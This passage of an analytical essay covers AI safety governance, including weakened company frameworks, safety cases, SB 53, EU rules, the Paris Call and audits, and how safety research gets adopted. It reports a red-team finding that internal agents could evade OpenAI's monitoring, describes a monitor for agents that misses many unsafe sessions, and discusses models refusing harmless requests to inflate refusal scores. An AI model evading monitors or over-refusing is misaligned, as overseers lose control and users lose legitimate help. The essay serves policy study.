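Companies can also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's limits had applied to AI that sped up research substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

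The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we count each as a strengthening, weakened commitments make up 48% of all changes. Some weakenings may also be sensible, such as dropping a test that turned out to be useless. Readers often can't tell which ones are from the companies' explanations, because the companies didn't mention 30% of the changes and described another 34% only in general terms. Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently.

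### Safety cases, borrowed from nuclear power

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and it later spread to aviation, railways and other fields.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top is the main claim, for example that an AI model will not lead to a catastrophe. The branches below it are hazards that could make the claim false, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon. For each hazard, the engineers explain how they control it at every stage of the system's life and point to the evidence. One branch might look like this.

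| Stage | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The model never learned the most dangerous details | Records of what the developers removed from the training data |
| Release | Filters block most of what the model might still reveal | Results of attacks by expert testers |
| After release | Staff will notice new tricks in time to respond | Monitoring logs and practice drills |

The argument matters as much as the evidence. If testers fail to get dangerous instructions from a model in 500 attempts, someone still has to explain why 500 attempts by those testers are enough. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

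Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases have drifted away from the method used in nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design, and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write theirs once a model is finished, to justify releasing it, and argue mainly that tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and the tests before release are only one step. Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI safety case that cited evidence for its claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" without any argument linking the evidence to the claim.

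They warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. That would be a form of symbolic adoption, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Some AI researchers partly share this worry. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of building a case for one conclusion.

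The criticism is fair, but the original method may not fit AI well. Aircraft engineers can explain the shape and material of every part because they chose them, whereas AI developers choose the data and the training method and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Feakins and colleagues show how a fuller case might look for two hazards, though they have not tried it on a real model under development. At the least, companies could start the argument before training, when they can still change the data.

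### Laws, declarations and outside assessors in 2026

Governments and companies took several new steps in 2026, with very different force.

| Step | Effect on companies' practice |
|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (January) | Compels large developers to publish a framework and follow it |
| EU duties for high-risk AI (postponed in July) | Compel nothing until December 2027 |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI (October and November) | Check practice, with the companies' permission |
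| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November) | Announces intentions |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Steptoe, another law firm, says the law covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, roughly 320 times the number used to train GPT-3.

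The law did not cause companies to adopt frameworks in the first place. According to its text, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that, across American states up to June 2026, the stricter AI bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Voluntary adoption can therefore make a law easier to pass, a possibility that the essay on optional research does not consider. But a law that copies common practice mainly affects companies that lag behind or would otherwise have given up their frameworks.

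SB 53 is also limited because companies write the promises they have to keep. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. If a promised test would delay a release by a month and cost $20 million in lost sales (an invented figure), skipping the test and paying the fine would be cheaper, unless the bad publicity cost more. A company could also avoid the risk of a fine by promising less. It has to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but it doesn't have to list each commitment it has weakened. In the revisions Zhu studied, companies didn't spell out 60% of the changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. That difference means little with only eight revisions to compare, but it is no evidence that the law made companies more open.

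The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because the law itself sets out what companies must do. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Under the decision rule, the avoided penalty for these duties stays at zero until those dates. Companies that had prepared early gained no legal benefit, and they may prepare later next time.

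The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five working days. The AI Office can therefore compare versions without relying on the developer's summary.

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, is worded more strongly than either law but sets no penalties or deadlines. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to have ways of shutting their models down, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise strict compliance with national safety standards, but this adds little in countries without such standards. The signatories also commit to sharing information and reporting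 incidents, but leave the details open. They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. If the essay on optional research is right, the companies that stay out of such agreements are the ones that matter most.

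Audits could show whether companies do what they say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the best audits reached only the first level, and nobody yet knew how to carry out the top two. Several co-authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they stand to gain if audits become common.

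Access has improved since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. Both companies let the assessors publish their findings but can remove confidential details, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay.

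One earlier assessment suggests that this kind of checking can change what a company does. Two outside researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. It may have been planning to do so anyway, but nobody could have found the gap from its published framework.

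Outsiders still see less evidence than assessors do. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as before. The published report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could have helped other developers speed up. That may well have been a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

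## How should safety research be packaged so that developers use it?

Laws and audits raise the penalty for not using a safety method. Researchers have little control over penalties, but they can make a method cheaper and easier to use. Encryption became much more widely used once software made it easier to use, even though the underlying mathematics stayed hard.

### Encryption that most people could not use

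PGP is a program for encrypting and signing email. Each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The sender signs a message with their own private key, and anyone can check the signature with the sender's public key.

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, encryption software with attractive buttons and menus. Its maker advertised it as suitable for novices. The 12 participants were all experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and they could email questions to a tester who posed as the rest of the campaign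 team.

Only four of the 12 participants completed the task. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it, and only two of those seven later encrypted it correctly. One participant created a new key pair for each colleague. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically.

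Whitten and Tygar thought security software needed to be designed differently from other software. People sit down to send an email, not to manage their security, so they put off learning about it or assume it is working. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because once a secret has gone out unprotected, nobody can be sure an attacker hasn't read it.

Twelve people is a small sample, but a test about 15 years later had an even worse result. Researchers at Brigham Young University gave ten pairs of people Mailvelope, a more modern PGP program, and only one pair managed to communicate securely, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

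### Taking the decisions away from the user

WhatsApp solved the adoption problem by giving its users almost nothing to decide. In late 2014 it began adding the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. None of its messages had this protection before. By April 2016, WhatsApp had more than a billion users and used the protocol for every message between up-to-date versions of the app.

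| Task | PGP 5.0 | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Create the keys | The user does it | The app does it during installation |
| Find the other person's public key | The user searches a key server or asks by email | WhatsApp's server supplies it |
| Decide whether to encrypt | The user decides for each message | The app always encrypts |
| Check that the key belongs to the right person | The user examines signatures on the key | Two users can compare a code, if they want to |

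Websites had a similar problem. To offer an encrypted connection, a site needs a certificate, a file that links its address to its public key. Owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free. A program on the owner's server requests one, proves that it controls the address (for example, by adding to the site a file that Let's Encrypt specifies), installs the certificate and renews it before it expires.

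The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 80% in early 2020. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause. Google had started to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014. Its Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords "Not secure" in January 2017, and it extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Site owners therefore faced a new penalty for not encrypting while the cost of encrypting was falling, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The changes probably also helped each other, since browser makers could more easily pressure small sites to encrypt when certificates were free.

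WhatsApp's case is clearer because its users got encryption without doing anything differently. This packaging let one company adopt encryption for a billion people, so only the company had to be persuaded.

### Cyclone and Rust

The programming language C lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, such as the space just past the end of a list. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades. In the early 2000s, researchers at AT&T and Cornell University built Cyclone, a version of C that prevents these errors with extra checks and with notes that the programmer adds to the code. It looked enough like C that programmers could convert existing programs, but hardly any companies used it, and its creators stopped supporting it after a few years.

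Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, uses some of the same ideas. In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler rejects any program that could use the memory after its owner is gone. It also allows either many readers or one writer at a time, which prevents data races.

Rust did better than Cyclone, even though it is less like C and programmers have more to learn. That is the opposite of what we would expect from the rule that a method should fit existing habits. Rust came with error messages that suggest fixes, a standard tool for downloading and building other people's code, and a promise that new versions would not break old programs. It also had paid staff, because Mozilla wanted a safer way to write its browser, and other large companies later helped fund the language. The two languages differ in too many ways for us to tell which of these advantages mattered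 most. Attacks that exploit memory errors had also become more expensive for companies by 2015.

Google's Android operating system provides the best figures on what Rust achieved.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all its security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | – |
| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The figures for 2019 and 2022, and the fall in the share to 24%, come from the security company ThreatDown, and the count for 2024 from The Hacker News (2025). The latest share comes from Google's Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*. He also estimates how common these flaws are in Rust code. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and its engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw in them, which they fixed before release:

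1 flaw ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 flaws per million lines

The figure for Android's older C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million. One flaw is little to base an estimate on, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if they had missed four out of five flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be a thousand times lower.

Google's developers also worked faster in Rust. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the difference could come from teams choosing Rust for simpler parts of the system. Still, a manager who cared only about speed would have a reason to use Rust. Google also benefited without having to rewrite Android, because its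 strategy was to prevent flaws in new code.

### Six principles, and how good the evidence is

These cases, and the earlier ones from formal methods, suggest six principles for packaging.

| Principle | Case | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make safe behaviour the default | WhatsApp's encryption | Measured before and after |
| Fit the existing workflow | Infer's comments during code review | Measured comparison, but not a controlled one |
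| Allow a small trial | Rust in new Android code | Measured results, with no full rewrite to compare |
| Solve a problem the developer already has | TLA+ for the S3 team at AWS | Case report |
| Show results quickly | Proof tools | Expert opinion |
| Fund maintenance | Rust, compared with Cyclone | Expert opinion and a contrast between two cases |

Only the first two are based on a direct comparison between two ways of delivering the same thing, such as Infer's overnight reports and its code review comments.

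The case for tools that give quick results rests mostly on what users say they want. One person interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* gets annoyed if a proof takes more than ten seconds, and another called it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback. A third warned that people who try a new way of working and hit a barrier "go to their familiar way of working". Several interviewees also said it helped to show colleagues a concrete case where a program fails. These interviews don't measure how many more people would use a faster tool.

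In the same interviews, 22 of the 29 people said that how critical the software is should largely decide whether to verify it, and the researchers recommend concentrating on the most critical parts. A team could start with a small trial on the code that checks passwords, for example, and test the rest normally.

Maintenance matters more for AI than for most software because AI systems change so fast. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, who say that new uses and risks appear so quickly that developers struggle to keep safety tools up to date. Developers also face many tools that do the same job and often don't work together. This mostly affects people who build on open models, because companies that sell access to closed models usually include some safety filters. The experts' advice to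 adopt shared standards is plausible, but they did not test whether doing so would increase use.

Making a safety feature the default can also conflict with starting with a small trial, because a default reaches everybody at once. WhatsApp reduced this risk by introducing end-to-end encryption for text messages on Android phones first, then extending it to other messages and phones over the next year and a half.

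### An example: a monitor for AI agents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds and worries that the agent will sometimes send money or private data to the wrong person. In one method from research, a second model, called the monitor, reads the record of each session and labels it safe or unsafe.

R-Judge is a benchmark for this task, with 571 records of agents at work, of which 52.7% are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined how well it and three other benchmarks help a developer choose a model. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the monitor catches):

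F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The company needs two other numbers: how many unsafe sessions a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. It can calculate both from figures that Wang and colleagues publish. The table does this for an invented workload of 10,000 sessions a day, 50 of them unsafe.

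| Monitor | Unsafe records caught | Safe records wrongly flagged | Unsafe sessions caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 50 | 9,950 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 39% | 46 | 3,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 14% | 42 | 1,400 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 28 | 300 |

If the company's staff can check 350 alarms a day, o3-mini is the best choice. They can check all of its alarms and find the 28 unsafe sessions. With DeepSeek-V3, they could check only about a quarter of the alarms and would find about ten unsafe sessions, unless they had a way to pick out the most serious ones. On F1, the order is reversed: o3-mini scores 0.70, and DeepSeek-V3 works out at about 0.85. (These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a company would test newer ones, but it would need the same two numbers.)

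A research paper can stop there, but a developer also needs to know what the monitor runs on, what it costs and what to do when it raises an alarm. To make it usable, the method might come with a one-page description like this one. The details are invented, except for R-Judge's records and the two rates taken from it.

| Item | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent sends money or data to someone who should not have it |
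| Code | A program that reads the logs the agent already produces |
| Test data | R-Judge's 571 records for a first try, then 400 of the company's own sessions, which staff replace every three months |
| Computing cost | 8,000 tokens per session at $0.50 per million, or $40 a day |
| False-alarm rate | 3% of safe sessions, with 55% of unsafe sessions caught |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the refunds agent |
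| Decision | An alarm holds the refund until a person has checked it; if staff confirm more than 40 unsafe sessions in a day, the agent may only draft refunds for approval |

The company's own test data matters most, because the monitor may do much better or worse on refunds than on R-Judge's records. But with one unsafe session in 200, staff would have to read about 20,000 sessions to find 100 unsafe ones, so they would probably have to stage some of the unsafe ones.

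Staff time is the biggest expense, and it is also easy to miss. Computing costs $40 a day, but if each of the 328 daily alarms takes two minutes to check, the staff need about 11 hours a day. A team that knew only about the computing cost would switch the monitor on and then stop reading the alarms.

The last two rows are there because responsible-AI tools often failed when nobody had the authority to act on a result. The description also lets the engineer test the monitor on last week's logs for $280 and see what it would have caught before it delays any customer's refund.

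### When the simple version is no longer safe

The monitor in this example misses 45% of unsafe sessions. If the company tells customers that it "monitors every session for safety", the statement is true but suggests far more protection than they get. The main objection to packaging is that a simplified method can lose the property that made it worth using and still keep its name.

Both encryption successes gave up some protection. WhatsApp's users rely on its server to hand out the right keys, and anyone who controlled the server could hand out false ones. Users can detect this by comparing codes, but only if they know about the feature and bother to use it. A free certificate from Let's Encrypt shows only that somebody controls a web address, so a fraudster's site can have one.

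These were probably good tradeoffs, because most people gained protection against ordinary eavesdropping. Whitten and Tygar had similarly recommended in 1999 that PGP stop showing beginners its ratings of how much to trust each key, since beginners mainly fear eavesdroppers rather than attackers who plant false keys. They expected some security experts to find this alarming.

With AI, it is harder to tell what a simplification has lost. Developers often reduce a model's safety to its score on a benchmark, and the score may mostly reflect how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this as follows:

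1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

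The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on d, the difference between a model's two ranks, and n, the number of models:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4 and 3, the squared differences between the ranks sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8, or 80%.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
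|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally right | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

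The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks track capability at least as well as a typical ability test. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, reports that around half of the benchmarks examined correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks, and present the result as progress in safety. The researchers call this safetywashing and point out that it may not be deliberate.

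Ren and colleagues give an example of how a warning can be overlooked. BBQ tests for social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names somebody may be relying on a stereotype. In the other kind, the text does contain the answer, and BBQ's creators included these questions mainly as a comparison. Scores on the second kind have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other developers still reported them as a measure of safety.

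A commenter on the summary objected that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have done more safety work on them. In that case, the correlation would be evidence about the history of AI more than about the benchmark. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show a cause and may change with new models or safety techniques, but still considered them a practical first step toward working out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

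A high correlation makes the score poor evidence that a particular safety method worked, but the improvement may still be worthwhile. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say, because a test that measured nothing would have one too.

Later studies broadly support the worry but make it more specific. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more with scores on tests of ability than with each other. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were different. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also refuses harmless requests. A company can therefore raise its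 refusal score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, so developers need to see both scores.

The way a benchmark is scored can affect its results more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks in which an AI model judges the answers resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. They also confirmed that overall accuracy on BBQ correlates more with reasoning than with bias, and they note that this score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things.

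Other tests show a much weaker link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from the safetywashing study to compare nine benchmarks that do not simply track capability. Apart from three tests of jailbreak resistance (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), many of the benchmarks hardly agreed with each other, so no single score could represent all nine.

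The agent benchmarks have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, the same model labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe, the worst result of all. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a model may look safe because it is incompetent.

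A single pass rate can also hide how often people meet a problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and that only 36 benchmarks distinguished minor harm from serious harm. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common each type of request is in real use. For the model Claude 3 Haiku, their figures give:

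self-harm: 2.2% failures × 0.05% of requests ≈ 1 in 90,000

sexual content: 15.2% failures × 5.93% of requests ≈ 1 in 110

The paper gives about 1 in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula. The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. Any developer can do this calculation, and it includes information that the pass rate omits. But it leaves out severity, and one answer that encourages self-harm may be far worse than many explicit stories.

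### What should stay difficult

A researcher can check for this kind of loss by writing one sentence that states what the method guarantees, then asking after each simplification whether the sentence is still true. By this test, most of PGP's complications are unnecessary. For example, messages stay just as secret if users no longer create their own keys. But if a company builds a gatekeeper for AI actions and leaves out the model of the world because it is too hard to build, the result is a filter whose chance of failure nobody can calculate.

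Some proposals should therefore stay difficult, at least for the people who build them. The guarantee may depend on the hard part, as it does for the gatekeeper, and attackers will look for whatever a simpler version leaves out. For example, a developer who replaced a proof of certified robustness with 1,000 random tests would lose protection against someone who searches for the one small change that causes an error. Partial versions are also more dangerous when a mistake is permanent. Yudkowsky argued this against a partly safe AI, though his argument depended on assumptions that nobody could test.

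A difficult method can still gain users if only a few people have to do the difficult part. Intel had a handful of specialists do its proofs, and the Signal protocol's designers did the mathematics once for everybody. Researchers should look for ways to spare most users the difficult work before trying to eliminate it from the method.

A toolkit cannot always hide safety work from developers. Whitten and Tygar thought software could secure a communications channel automatically but could not decide which files to share, because only the user knows that. AI developers face many choices of this kind, such as which definition of fairness to apply, or how many harmless requests a model may refuse in order to stop one dangerous request. A toolkit that made such a choice by default would be easier to use, but its designers would be setting policy for companies they know nothing about.

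Nor can packaging finish unfinished research, such as Friendly AI.

Better packaging also has little effect when somebody else gets the benefit. With better tools, the invented company would have verified its software, but $100,000 of its $150,000 benefit came from cheaper repairs. If a method only prevented harm to other people, the company's benefit would be $50,000, and the remaining $50,000 cost of delay would cancel that out even if the tools were free. Unless a safety method improves the product, as training on human feedback did, developers need a reason to use it from liability, customers or the law.
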